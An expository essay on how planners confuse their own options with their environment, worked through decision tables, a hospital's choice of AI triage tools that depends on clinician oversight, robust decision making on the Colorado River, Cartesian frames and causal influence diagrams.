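# Confusing an agent's options with its environment in AI planning and safety cases

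## The two errors and a worked example

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain, separates a decision-maker's options from its environment. An option is something the decision-maker can bring about by deciding to. The environment is everything else that affects the outcome, including chance and the behaviour of other people, organisations and machines. Anyone who writes a plan has to draw this line, and can misplace it in either direction. Overstated control is the error of treating something that others or chance will settle as one's own choice, as when a software company plans as if it could decide when its customers install an update. Overlooked control is the error of treating something one could choose or change as fixed, as when the same company assumes it can't move its own release date.

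### Acts, states and outcomes

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954), Savage set out the notation that most decision theorists still use. A state is a description of everything in the world that is relevant to the decision. A consequence, which later authors mostly call an outcome, is anything that may happen to the person deciding. An act is a function that assigns one outcome to each state.

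In Leonard Savage's omelet example, five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, still in its shell, may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away unopened.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
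| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

The cook chooses the row, and the condition of the egg determines the column. The best cell is a six-egg omelet with no washing-up, but the cook obviously cannot choose it. The mistake is easier to make when it is less obvious that the agent does not control the column.

Savage anticipated two complaints about such tables, and his replies are a fair guide to repairing them. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg ruins an omelet, the table has too few columns, and the remedy is to split each state according to the answer, which makes four states. The table has too few rows if a ruined omelet would leave the cook choosing between toast and a restaurant. The remedy then is to replace "break into bowl" with several more detailed acts, such as "break into bowl, and have toast if it goes wrong".

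Whether something belongs in the rows or the columns depends on who is deciding. In *Decision Problems*, Bradley notes that flooding in low-lying areas is a state for someone buying a house but a consequence for the officials who make environmental rules. In *Uncertainty and Control*, Hansson (2017) describes a teacher and a student who may both be uncertain what grade the student will get. He calls the student's uncertainty epistemic, because the student lacks knowledge, and the teacher's agentive, because the teacher has yet to decide. An analysis borrowed from another organisation can therefore draw the line between options and environment in the wrong place even if all its factual claims are true.

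### What makes something an option

The formulas of decision theory don't prevent either error. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. But Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, pointed out that one can calculate an expected utility for any proposition, including the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. That proposition has a very high expected utility, but making it true is not an option for anyone. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, found that Savage's theory and its main rival, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's, mostly leave open what an option is. Savage's formal definition even includes acts that no one could perform, because it counts any pairing of states with outcomes as an act. Thoma observes in *Decision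 Theory* that Savage's result requires an act that would bring her great happiness even if the apocalypse came tomorrow.

So the list of options has to come from outside the formalism. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, proposes that, in the sense that matters for decision theory, an agent can do something if some decision open to her would bring it about. A hiker at a junction can go left or right because her direction depends on what she believes, wants and decides, whereas someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she thinks. Schwarz uses this test to define two conditions on a decision table. The first, Ability, says that a proposition is an option only if the agent can make it true, so the hiker's table may not include lifting off into the sky. The second, Cover, says that whatever the agent can make true must follow from choosing some option in the table,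 so a table that lists only the left turn is defective. He appeals to intuition for both conditions and doesn't prove them, but they closely match the two errors, since overstating an agent's control violates Ability and overlooking some of it violates Cover.

A subtler way to overstate an agent's control is to include a state of the environment in the description of an act. Schwarz imagines a person in front of a bush whose berries may be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. If they are blueberries, she can eat a blueberry, but "eat a blueberry" is still a bad row for her decision table. The probability of poisoning given that she eats a blueberry is about zero, so eating can have the higher expected utility even when she is nearly sure that the bush is tutsan. The row has to be "eat a berry from this bush". "Deploy the tool with proper human review" is a bad row for the same reason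 whenever someone else is responsible for the review.

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, attacked a related assumption, that an agent who chooses an act will succeed in performing it. In his example, he is choosing between a movie and a book. He would enjoy the movie more, but there is a 50% chance that the only bus there will be on strike. The expected value of going to the movie is an average over what happens if he goes, so the chance of a strike doesn't affect it. He reports that decision analysts fix this by rewording that row of the decision table as "try to go to the movie", which moves the strike into the columns. Pollock was not satisfied, because a person can fail even to try, and he argued that any ordinary act can fail. Hedden narrowed the options further, to the decisions a person can make now, a view that matters most for plans that stretch over time.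 For a practical analysis, the analysts' rewording is probably enough. If the chance of failing even to try is large, it can have its own column.

Overlooked control also raises the question of blame. Schwarz considers an agent who believes that her options are A and B when they are really A and C. A theory of what it is rational to do given one's beliefs arguably should not tell her to do C, since she has no idea that C is open to her. So overlooked control need not be irrational, but it is still a defect in the analysis. To fix it, someone has to look for the missing option, because more careful arithmetic will not reveal it.

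### The hospital's choice

A hospital is choosing between two AI triage tools, programs that rank arriving patients by urgency. Tool A is the more capable of the two, but it makes occasional serious mistakes that a clinician reading its output would catch. It is worth 10 to the hospital if clinicians check its output and −10 if they do not. Tool B is cruder and safe to leave alone, and is worth 4 either way. Clinicians check with probability 0.6. (The numbers are invented, and the units do not matter.)

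| Option | Clinicians check (0.6) | Clinicians do not check (0.4) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool A | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Tool B | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Tool A comes to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. Of the two, the hospital should buy B.

Managers who look for the highest number in the table find the 10 and buy A. In a meeting, someone would propose to "deploy A with clinician oversight", and the minutes would record this as a decision. But whether the checking happens depends on the clinicians on the night shift. The hospital employs them and can order them to check. Giving that order is an act available to the managers, but whether the clinicians comply is a state. The managers' choice is worth 2 when they could have had 4, so overstating their control has lost them 2.

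Now suppose the hospital could pay 3 for extra staffing, which would raise the probability of checking to 0.95. Tool A would then be worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9 before the staffing cost and 6 after it.

| Option | Probability of checking | Value if checked | Value if not | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool A | 0.6 | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Tool A with extra staffing | 0.95 | 7 | −13 | 6 |
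| Tool B | 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An analyst who treats the 0.6 as a fact about clinicians leaves out the middle row and recommends B. Her arithmetic is correct, but the hospital ends up with 4 when it could have had 6, a loss of 2 due to overlooked control.

The two losses are equal only because of the numbers in this example. The errors can also combine. To a planner who already counts the checking as chosen, extra staffing seems to lose 3 for no benefit, because the best cell in the staffing row is 7, against 10 without it. A planner who compares options by their best cells therefore rejects extra staffing, even with the row in plain view, and chooses plain A, which is worth 2 when 6 was available. The loss is now 4. This is probably the most worrying pattern in practice, because believing that a safeguard is already in place removes the reason to pay for it.

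The right purchase depends on the probability of checking, p. Plain A is worth 20p − 10, so it beats B only when p is above 0.7. Adding staffing at a price of 3 raises that threshold to 0.85. If the extra staff brought checking up to only 0.8, A with staffing would be worth 3 and B would be the right purchase. A hospital in this position should get good evidence for the 0.95 before it spends the money.

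### Best case, expected value and worst case

Write a for an act, s for a state, u(a, s) for the value of the outcome they produce together, and p(s | a) for the probability of the state if the planner performs the act. Then for any table with finitely many cells:

maxₐ,ₛ u(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ p(s | a) · u(a, s) ≥ maxₐ minₛ u(a, s)

The left term is the best cell in the table, the middle term is the expected value of the best act, and the right term is the best of the worst cases, which is the most the planner can ensure whatever the environment does. A weighted average of the numbers in a row lies between the smallest and the largest of them. This is true of every row, so the order is the same after taking the maximum over rows. For the hospital with the staffing row included, the three figures are 10, 6 and 4.

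The 6 is a forecast: if many hospitals in the same position bought A with extra staffing, and the probabilities were right, they would average about 6. The 4 is a guarantee, as reliable as the list of states behind it. The 10 is the best cell in the table, and the hospital should expect it from tool A only if the clinicians were certain to check, which they are not. Because the best cell ignores probability, it would still be 10 if the rate of checking fell from 0.6 to 0.06, although plain A would then be worth −8.8. Adding an act or a state to the table can raise the best cell but never lower it, so a planner who relies on that figure will rate a plan more highly the more lucky accidents she thinks of. The figure is useful only as a ceiling. If even 10 would not be good enough, the hospital needs different options.

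Decision theorists do study the rule of choosing by best cells, which they call maximax. Peterson, in *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, lists it with its pessimistic counterpart, maximin, among the rules for decisions under ignorance, where the planner has no probabilities. The University of Idaho textbook chapter *Decision theory* treats the two as extremes of the Hurwicz criterion, which gives a weight α to the best outcome and the rest to the worst. An α of 1 is maximax and an α of 0 is maximin. Under this criterion, tool A scores 20α − 10 and beats B once α passes 0.7, the same threshold as for the probability of checking, p. The two thresholds share only their arithmetic, since α measures the manager's optimism and p measures how likely the clinicians are to check.

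A manager who knowingly adopts maximax is an optimist and need not be confused. A manager who overstates the hospital's control makes the same purchase, but does so because they believe the hospital can pick the column. This mistake may be easier to correct. It is hard to argue someone out of optimism, but a planner who has miscounted the options may only need to be asked who will do the checking.

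### Influence without choice

The hospital does not choose whether clinicians check, but its staffing budget affects how likely they are to do so. Because an agent can influence a state without choosing it, the formula uses p(s | a), the probability of the state given the act, instead of the unconditional p(s). Thoma illustrates the difference with a decision about whether to live on a boat for a year. If moving aboard would somehow make the boat more likely to be seaworthy, using p(s) can wrongly make staying at home look better.

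A planner's choice can also make a bad outcome more likely. In Bradley's example, a person with fire insurance may take less care, so selling the policy makes a fire more likely. Insurers call this moral hazard. Similarly, if clinicians at the hospital came to trust tool A and stopped reading its output, buying it would itself lower the 0.6.

Savage's theory has no room for such dependence, since it applies only where the states are independent of the act. One can meet that requirement by redefining the states until nothing the planner does affects them. For the hospital, this means sorting occasions by what the clinicians would do under each level of staffing. On the assumption that extra staff never cause anyone to stop checking, the figures already given imply three groups:

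| Option | Would check anyway (0.6) | Would check only with extra staff (0.35) | Would not check (0.05) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool A | 10 | −10 | −10 | 2 |
| Tool A with extra staffing | 7 | 7 | −13 | 6 |
| Tool B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The expected values are the same as before, but the table now makes clear that the staffing money helps only in the middle column. This reframing requires the hospital to know what clinicians would do in circumstances it has not yet created, and Bradley warns that such reframing can be very difficult. He prefers Jeffrey's version of the theory, in which the probability of a state may depend on the act. In either version, a factor that the planner can influence but not control belongs in the table twice, as a column because its value remains uncertain and as a row for the effort to influence it. Analysts in robust decision making,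 a method for planning under deep uncertainty, make this distinction between "levers" and "exogenous uncertainties".

### Names for the error

Confusing options with environment has no settled name. The nearest is "illusion of control", a term from psychology. Hansson explains it as overestimating one's chances of succeeding in what one tries or, in his own terms, as treating epistemic uncertainty as agentive. The term covers only overstated control, and it describes a state of mind, but a spreadsheet or computer program can contain the error even when nobody is under an illusion. Pollock's "action omnipotence" is narrower still, since it concerns whether an agent can perform her own acts, not what other people do.

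The error appears in causal diagrams that show a chance event as a decision, and in AI planners that search over actions and lucky results together. It also appears in governance plans and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), often as an ordinary sentence about what someone else will do. An example is "operators will review every alert", written by a person who is not an operator and does not employ any.

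## Sorting what you control from what you do not

A planner can catch a sentence like "operators will review every alert" by asking who decides each factor in the plan. Robust decision making includes a routine for this. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed the method for deep uncertainty, where the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely various futures are, or how to value the results. Planners sort the factors into lists before running any simulation, and a factor in the wrong list will distort everything calculated from it.

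### Levers, uncertainties, relationships and measures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sorts the factors that affect a decision into four lists, known together as XLRM.

| List | What goes in it | For the hospital choosing a triage tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exogenous uncertainties (X) | Factors outside the decision-makers' control that may affect whether their strategy succeeds | How often clinicians check the tool's output at each staffing level |
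| Levers (L) | Near-term actions that the decision-makers can combine into strategies | Which tool to buy, and whether to pay for extra staff |
| Relationships (R) | The ways in which levers and uncertainties together produce results, usually in the form of a simulation model | Tool A is worth 10 if clinicians check and −10 if they do not, tool B is worth 4, and staffing costs 3 |
| Measures (M) | The standards for ranking the results | Value to the hospital |

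These are the parts of a decision table under other names. Each row is a combination of levers, each column is a future state of the world, and the measures supply the values in the cells. Lempert and colleagues define a future state of the world as a particular choice of uncertainties and relationships. It is easy to forget that relationships belong in the columns. If nobody knows at what level pollution starts to do abrupt damage, the formula that links pollution to damage is as far outside the planner's control as the weather.

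Their demonstration concerned economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. At first it had a single lever, a pollution tax that would speed up the "decoupling rate", the rate at which innovation reduces the pollution from each unit of economic output. They put the decoupling rate itself under X, along with the cost and effectiveness of government intervention. This sorting is careful because a government can pass a tax but cannot decide how inventive industry will be in response. A hastier analyst might have listed "double the decoupling rate" as a lever.

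Later in the analysis they added a near-term milestone limiting how fast emissions may grow, which is harder to defend as a lever. They assumed that once decision-makers had set a milestone, society would adjust its policies until innovation was fast enough to meet it. Decision-makers can set a target, but meeting it depends on many other people, so this assumption comes close to listing an outcome as a lever.

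### Whose levers?

A carbon tax is a lever for the finance ministry that sets the rate, but an uncertainty for a cement firm deciding whether to build a new kiln. The kiln is the firm's lever, and the ministry has to treat it as an uncertainty when estimating how much revenue the tax will raise. Because the same item can be correctly classified either way depending on who is deciding, the sorting has to start by naming a specific decision-maker, and "we" or "the sector" is too vague.

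Lempert and colleagues deliberately did not specify who would use their analysis, and suggested imagining it at the disposal of a United Nations environmental summit. They also set aside the question of how one region's policies might affect another's. These omissions do little harm in a demonstration, and they warned that theirs could not support real policy conclusions, mainly because it had so few levers. In a real plan, the omissions would matter a great deal. A summit can adopt a text, but each government decides whether to tax its own polluters, so a worldwide pollution tax is not a lever for anyone. They were more careful about time, and put "future decisionmakers", with their information, values and capabilities, under X.

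*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes exactly what happens to the lists when the decision-maker changes. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of acts open to an agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of act and state. It is a decision table with worlds in its cells instead of values. Each frame is one of many ways to divide the same world into an agent and an environment.

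Suppose a team has two members, one choosing x and the other choosing y, while the environment supplies z. The result is f(x, y, z). In the team's frame, an act is a pair (x, y) and the environment is z. In the frame of the member who chooses x, the act is x alone and the environment is the pair (y, z). Garrabrant and his co-authors call moving a choice from the act to the environment externalizing, and the reverse internalizing. The function f is the same in both frames, so an analysis can correctly describe what leads to what and still list the wrong options.

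At the hospital, let x be the purchase and y be whether the clinicians check. Managers and clinicians acting together can choose the row "buy A and check its output", which is worth 10. If the clinicians' choice is moved into the environment, the managers can choose only "buy A" in place of that row, and it is worth 10 or −10 depending on y. So "the hospital can get 10" is true if "the hospital" means the whole staff, but false if it means only the managers. Anyone who includes the whole team's options in a plan needs some reason to expect the team to act as one, such as a signed agreement or an authority that every member obeys.

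### Stress-testing a strategy

In a conventional analysis, the analyst forecasts the future and then looks for the strategy that best suits the forecast. In robust decision making, the analyst starts with a strategy and looks for futures in which it fails. The method has five steps.

1. The decision-makers and their analysts draw up the four lists.
2. A computer simulates each candidate strategy in a large number of futures, from hundreds to millions. Each run combines one strategy with one setting of the uncertainties.
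3. The analysts search the results for conditions that separate failures from successes. They often use "scenario discovery" algorithms, which look for a short description, such as "rainfall below this level and demand above that one", that covers most of the failures and few of the successes.
4. They set out the trade-offs between strategies, for example reliability against cost.
5. They devise strategies that repair the weaknesses, think of new futures that might break those, and run the simulations again.

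The goal is a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. Analysts often measure this by regret, the gap between what a strategy achieves in a given future and what the best available strategy would have achieved there:

regret(a, e) = maxₐ′ u(a′, e) − u(a, e)

Here a is the strategy being judged, a′ ranges over all the candidates, e is a future and u is the value of the result. Regret is zero for the best strategy in that future. The formula uses no probabilities, which makes it appealing when nobody trusts them. However, Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot prove one strategy better than another over all possible futures. It can only test a claim against a large and well-chosen sample of them.

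The stress test is better at catching factors wrongly placed under X than factors wrongly placed under L. If analysts put a factor under X when the decision-maker could have changed it, they have a good chance of noticing, because scenario discovery may single it out as a cause of failure and someone can then ask whether it could be changed. But if they put a factor under L when others control it, it takes whatever value the strategy gives it in every run. For example, if analysts code checking by clinicians as a lever, no simulation will include a future in which the clinicians refuse to check. Doubtful factors should therefore start under X and move to L only when someone can name the decision that would settle them.

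*A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 28 guides and 16 software tools for this family of methods. It found that practical use was still limited and that the material leaned towards water management, the field of one of the largest applications so far.

### The Colorado River Basin Study

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in the American Southwest. A 1922 compact splits 15 million acre-feet a year evenly between an Upper Basin (Wyoming, Utah, Colorado and New Mexico) and a Lower Basin (Nevada, Arizona and California). A 1944 treaty allots Mexico another 1.5 million. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep, or about 1,230 cubic metres. In 2010 the seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, began a joint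 study of whether the river would have enough water to meet these obligations over the following fifty years. They published it in 2012, with RAND's help on the analysis.

The decision-makers were the seven states and the Bureau acting together. They put the river's future flow, the demand for water and reservoir operations under X. They drew the flows from historical measurements, reconstructions of the ancient climate and climate models. Combining 1,959 flow sequences with six demand scenarios and two operating scenarios gave 23,508 futures. The levers included conservation in cities and on farms, wastewater reuse, and desalination. They used the Bureau's planning model for R, which simulates the river and 12 reservoirs month by month to 2060.

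The two main measures were whether the Upper Basin would pass an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year downstream over any ten years, and whether the surface of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir in the Lower Basin, would stay above 1,000 feet.

Under existing management, both basins missed their goals in many futures. Scenario discovery linked the Lower Basin's failures to the combination of a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. The historical record already contained such conditions.

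The study then tested four portfolios of new measures. In futures where the supply declined, the two portfolios that did most to protect Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A portfolio that favoured environmental goals cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion and protected the lake less well. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012) reported in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* that urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination were consistently effective. Evan Bloom later repeated the analysis and found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was around 30%, everything on the study's list would probably not be enough, and the basin would need levers that the study had not considered, such as water pricing and markets.

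The study's levers belonged to eight parties acting together, and no single party could have used them all. This mattered when the rules for operating the two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, came up for renewal in 2026. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), the states failed to reach a consensus after four years of talks. The decision fell to the Secretary of the Interior, who needed different lists of what could and could not be controlled.

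The 2012 study had varied reservoir operation as an uncertainty, but it was now the Secretary's main lever. Conservation had been a lever in 2012, but much of it was now up to other people. The Bureau of Reclamation left specific Upper Basin conservation activities out of its analysis because they were still unknown and would not necessarily involve a federal decision. The plan imposed cuts on the Lower Basin and allowed voluntary reductions in the Upper Basin (Bolster, 2026, *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts*).

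One alternative, "Basic Coordination", covered only what federal officials could do under their existing authority if the states never agreed, including Lower Basin cuts of up to 1.48 million acre-feet, according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*. The U.S. Department of the Interior announced the final decision on 21 August in *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). The decision set guidelines for two years within a ten-year framework.

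The stress-testing continued with a new decision-maker. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) judged each alternative by how well it met its goals across a broad range of flows and by which flows were likely to make it fail. According to RiverWare (2026), whose software ran the model, analysts simulated every alternative over 400 flow sequences for the final version. They found that in critically dry futures even large and unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs.

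### A test for doubtful factors

A plan to "stabilise the reservoirs" would therefore promise something that the Secretary can make more likely but perhaps cannot guarantee. The Cartesian frames literature has a test for such cases. Let A be the agent's options, E the states of the environment and S a set of outcomes, and write a · e for the outcome of option a in environment e. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides that preceded the joint paper, defines three abilities:

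- The agent can ensure S if there is an a in A such that, for every e in E, a · e is in S.
- The agent can prevent S if there is an a in A such that, for every e in E, a · e is not in S.
- The agent controls S if it can both ensure and prevent S.

An outcome in S is merely possible if some a puts the result in S for some e, but no a does so for every e. On a decision table, the agent can ensure S if one whole row lies inside S, and can prevent it if one whole row lies outside. For S to be possible, a single cell is enough. The hospital's managers, with their three rows, have these abilities:

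| Statement | Can the managers ensure it? | Can they prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital buys tool B | Yes, by buying B | Yes, by buying A |
| The result is worth at least 4 | Yes, by buying B | No |
| The result is worth 10 | No | Yes, by buying B |
| Clinicians check the output of whichever tool the hospital buys | No | No |

All four statements are possible, but the managers control only the purchase. Overstating control means reading "some option makes the statement true in some environment" as "some option makes the statement true in every environment", a change of one word in the formula.

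A subtler mistake is to assume that because each way the clinicians might behave has a tool that suits it (A if they check, B if they do not), some single purchase suits both. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* illustrates the point with an umbrella. An agent who must decide before seeing the weather controls whether she carries an umbrella, but she cannot ensure that she carries one exactly when it rains. If she can look outside first, she gains two more options, "carry it only if it rains" and "carry it only if it is sunny", and can ensure the match. Learning something before choosing therefore gives an agent more control. Savage's cook does this when he breaks the sixth egg into a saucer, and the hospital could do it by running a trial and buying A only if the clinicians checked. The trial would ensure a good match only if they kept behaving as they had during it.

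Garrabrant also proved that, as long as the environment has at least one state, an agent cannot both observe and control the same fact. In his sense, an agent observes a fact if it can make any choice depend on it. This result gives a quick way to check a plan for consistency. Managers might list "clinicians will check every output" among their decisions and also promise to withdraw the tool if clinicians do not. The promise assumes that the managers will find out whether clinicians check, so the checking cannot also be the managers' choice. Adding dates usually resolves the conflict, because the managers can observe last month's checking and try to influence next month's.

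The test can be too strict. If the umbrella example has one more column, in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born, she no longer controls anything, because no row guarantees an umbrella. A determined critic can do the same to any plan. An operation called "assume" fixes this by deleting the column, which leaves the conditional claim that she controls whether she carries an umbrella if there is no meteor. Deleting columns or adding rows never reduces what an agent can ensure. So when a revised plan ensures something that the earlier version did not, a reviewer should check whether the revision added an option or merely left out a bad case.

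Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, draw the same distinction for actions whose effects are uncertain. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) calls a plan weak if it has a chance of reaching the goal and strong if it is guaranteed to.

They also define an intermediate kind, the strong cyclic plan, which works by trial and error. It may repeat indefinitely, but it always has some possibility of finishing, and whenever it finishes it has reached the goal. An example is paging a clinician until someone checks an alert. If each page succeeds with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the chance that five pages in a row fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But if the ward can be empty all night, the paging may reach a point where it can never succeed, and the plan is only weak.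 Whether the plan is classed as strong cyclic or weak therefore depends on whether the planner included the empty ward among the possible states.

### Factors you can influence but not settle

Most of the factors that people argue about are partly under the decision-maker's control. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses the term *manageability* for a weaker form of ensuring, in which an agent can bring about an outcome with a set degree of certainty, given how other agents behave. If the threshold is 90%, extra staffing makes checking manageable for the hospital, because it raises the rate to 95%. Without the extra staffing, the rate is 60% and checking is not manageable. The threshold is a matter of judgement, and a planner who sets it at 50% can call almost anything manageable.

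It is better to split the factor, putting the attempt to influence it under L and the response under X. "Clinicians check" then becomes a lever, "pay for extra staff", and two uncertainties, the rate of checking without the extra staff (p) and the rate with them (q). As before, plain A is worth 20p − 10 and beats B if p is above 0.7, while staffed A is worth 20q − 13 and beats B if q is above 0.85. Staffing is worth its price of 3 only if staffed A also beats plain A. For 20q − 13 to be greater than 20p − 10, the extra staff have to raise the rate of checking by more than 15 percentage points.

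Staffed A is the best purchase only if it meets both conditions. Even if staffing raised the rate by 30 points, from 0.5 to 0.8, B would still be the best purchase. If staffing raised the rate from 0.8 to 0.9, staffed A would be worth 5 and B only 4, but plain A would be worth 6. The original figures of 0.6 and 0.95 meet both conditions, so staffed A was the best purchase.

Now suppose the managers do not trust those figures and will say only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.7 and q between 0.75 and 1. They can still compare the options by their largest regret:

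| Option | Lowest value | Highest value | Largest regret | Where it occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool A | −2 | 4 | 9 | p = 0.4 and q = 1, where staffed A is worth 7 |
| Tool A with extra staffing | 2 | 7 | 2 | q = 0.75, where B is worth 4 |
| Tool B | 4 | 4 | 3 | q = 1, where staffed A is worth 7 |

Staffed A narrowly has the smallest worst regret. If q could fall below 0.7, staffed A's largest regret would rise above 3, and B would have the smallest instead. The managers should therefore spend their research budget on finding out how badly the staffed arrangement might work, since that evidence could change the decision and a more precise estimate of p within its range would not.

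Assumption-Based Planning, which RAND developed to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War, has useful names for what planners can do about a factor of this kind. It starts from the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they proved false. A shaping action makes such an assumption less likely to fail, a hedging action prepares for its failure, and a signpost is an event or trend that would show it failing. For the assumption that clinicians check, extra staffing is a shaping action, keeping a licence for tool B is a hedge, and a monthly audit of checking would provide the signpost. The managers can choose to do all three, even though they can't choose whether clinicians check.

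### Feedback between the lists

Critics can object that listing levers and uncertainties separately makes them look independent when they often affect each other. Savage's theory requires states that do not depend on the act, and Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, reads such requirements as advice on how to set up a decision. But a factor labeled "exogenous" may still depend on what the agent does.

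An agent's options and its environment can each affect the other. At the hospital, buying tool A may lower the rate of checking. On the Colorado, the environment affects which options are available. According to *Green Light for Adaptive Policies on the Colorado River*, very dry conditions tend to trigger the negotiated agreements, because they make people accept steps they would otherwise reject. A simulation that tries every portfolio in every future will therefore include some combinations that would probably never arise politically, such as costly joint conservation after a run of wet years.

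XLRM can represent feedback in R. If a lever changes an uncertain factor, the analyst can write the effect into the model and list its unknown strength under X. For the hospital, let d be the drop in checking as clinicians come to trust the tool. Staffed A then beats B only if q − d exceeds 0.85. If q starts at 0.95, the recommendation holds as long as the drop is less than ten percentage points, and the managers can ask whether a larger drop is plausible.

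Planners use adaptive strategies when the environment changes what the decision-maker should or can do. Lempert and colleagues write each strategy as a rule that starts with certain actions, monitors one or more trends and changes course in response. In the Colorado study, a simulated manager looked each year at the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and at the previous five years of river flow. When these fell below set thresholds, the manager started the next project on a list. Bloom compared such rules with fixed strategies. Leaving management as it was produced the most regret in dry futures, and building everything at once produced the most in wet ones. The adaptive rules did tolerably in both. Each rule is one row of the decision table, like "carry an umbrella only if it rains". The decision-maker can adopt it today without knowing the future, even though the actions it leads to will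 depend on that future.

This reply is good where analysts can describe the feedback, but less convincing where the environment contains people who know the rule and plan around it. A state that expects the Secretary to impose cuts when Lake Mead falls might conserve early or hold out for better terms, and a fixed equation in R is a poor model of either response. An adaptive rule also relies on officials to carry out later steps that may by then be expensive and unpopular. Bloom used his rule's thresholds to mark the points at which the basin's governments should hold a formal review, and did not expect them to follow the rule automatically.

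## Marking decisions and chance events in a causal diagram

XLRM leaves the links between factors inside a simulation model, where few readers will look. A causal influence diagram makes those links visible, and the shape of each node shows whether the agent decides it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a diagram as a set of nodes, of three kinds, joined by arrows that never form a loop.

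| Node | Drawn as | What it stands for | What the analyst supplies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Square | A choice by the agent | The possible choices |
| Chance | Circle | Anything relevant that the agent does not choose | Its probabilities, given the nodes with arrows into it |
| Utility | Diamond | Something the agent values | Its value, given the nodes with arrows into it |

An arrow normally means that one thing directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that when the agent chooses, it will know the value of the node the arrow comes from.

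Decision nodes are the only nodes for which the model contains no probabilities. Software that solves the diagram fills them in by finding the policy, or rule for choosing based on what the agent knows, that has the highest expected utility. A node's probabilities therefore come from evidence if it is drawn as a circle (a chance event) and from this search for the best result if it is drawn as a square (a decision).

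### The hospital as a diagram

The hospital's diagram has a square for the purchase (tool A, tool A with extra staffing, or tool B), a circle for whether clinicians check, and a diamond for the value to the hospital. Arrows run from the purchase to checking, from the purchase to the value, and from checking to the value. The circle holds two checking rates, 0.6 without the extra staff and 0.95 with them. The solver recommends tool A with extra staffing, as before.

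Now suppose the analyst draws "clinicians check" as a square. The rates of checking have nowhere to go, so they drop out of the model. Write a for the purchase, c for whether clinicians check and u for the value. The solver used to compute the first line below, and now computes the second:

maxₐ Σ꜀ P(c | a) · u(a, c) = 6

maxₐ max꜀ u(a, c) = 10

It recommends plain A at a value of 10, the same answer as picking the best cell in the table. The output looks like any other solution, so a reviewer should ask for the probability of checking. If the model doesn't contain that probability, the node has the wrong shape.

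When an analyst overlooks an agent's control over an event, the diagram is usually missing an arrow. If the analyst leaves out the arrow from the purchase to checking, the checking rate in the model stays at 0.6 whatever the hospital buys. Staffed A then comes to 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × (−13) = −1, and the solver recommends B.

A false information link also overstates control, though less drastically. Suppose the hospital's clinicians all belong to one of the three groups set out earlier (would check anyway, only with extra staff, or not at all), with the same probabilities. An arrow from their group to the purchase would mean that the managers know which group they employ before they buy. The solver would then pick plain A for the first group, staffed A for the second and B for the third, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.05 × 4 = 8.65. If the managers can't find out the group in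 time, the diagram overstates the expected value by 2.65. If they can, say through a trial, 2.65 is the most they should give up for that information. Everitt and colleagues call such a gain the value of information, and they allow the extra link only from nodes that the decision does not affect. A link from checking to the purchase would make a loop, since the purchase affects the checking.

### Conditioning and intervening

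Even a diagram with the right shapes gives a wrong answer if the analyst fills a circle with the wrong kind of probability. Conditioning means updating on the news that something happened, and intervening means making it happen. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal models, writes the second as do(x). In the model, do(x) replaces whatever normally determines X with the fixed value x. This cuts every arrow into X and leaves the rest of the diagram alone. If z ranges over the direct causes of X, the two operations give:

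P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

The formulas differ only in the last factor. Learning that X took the value x is evidence about what caused it, but setting X to x is not.

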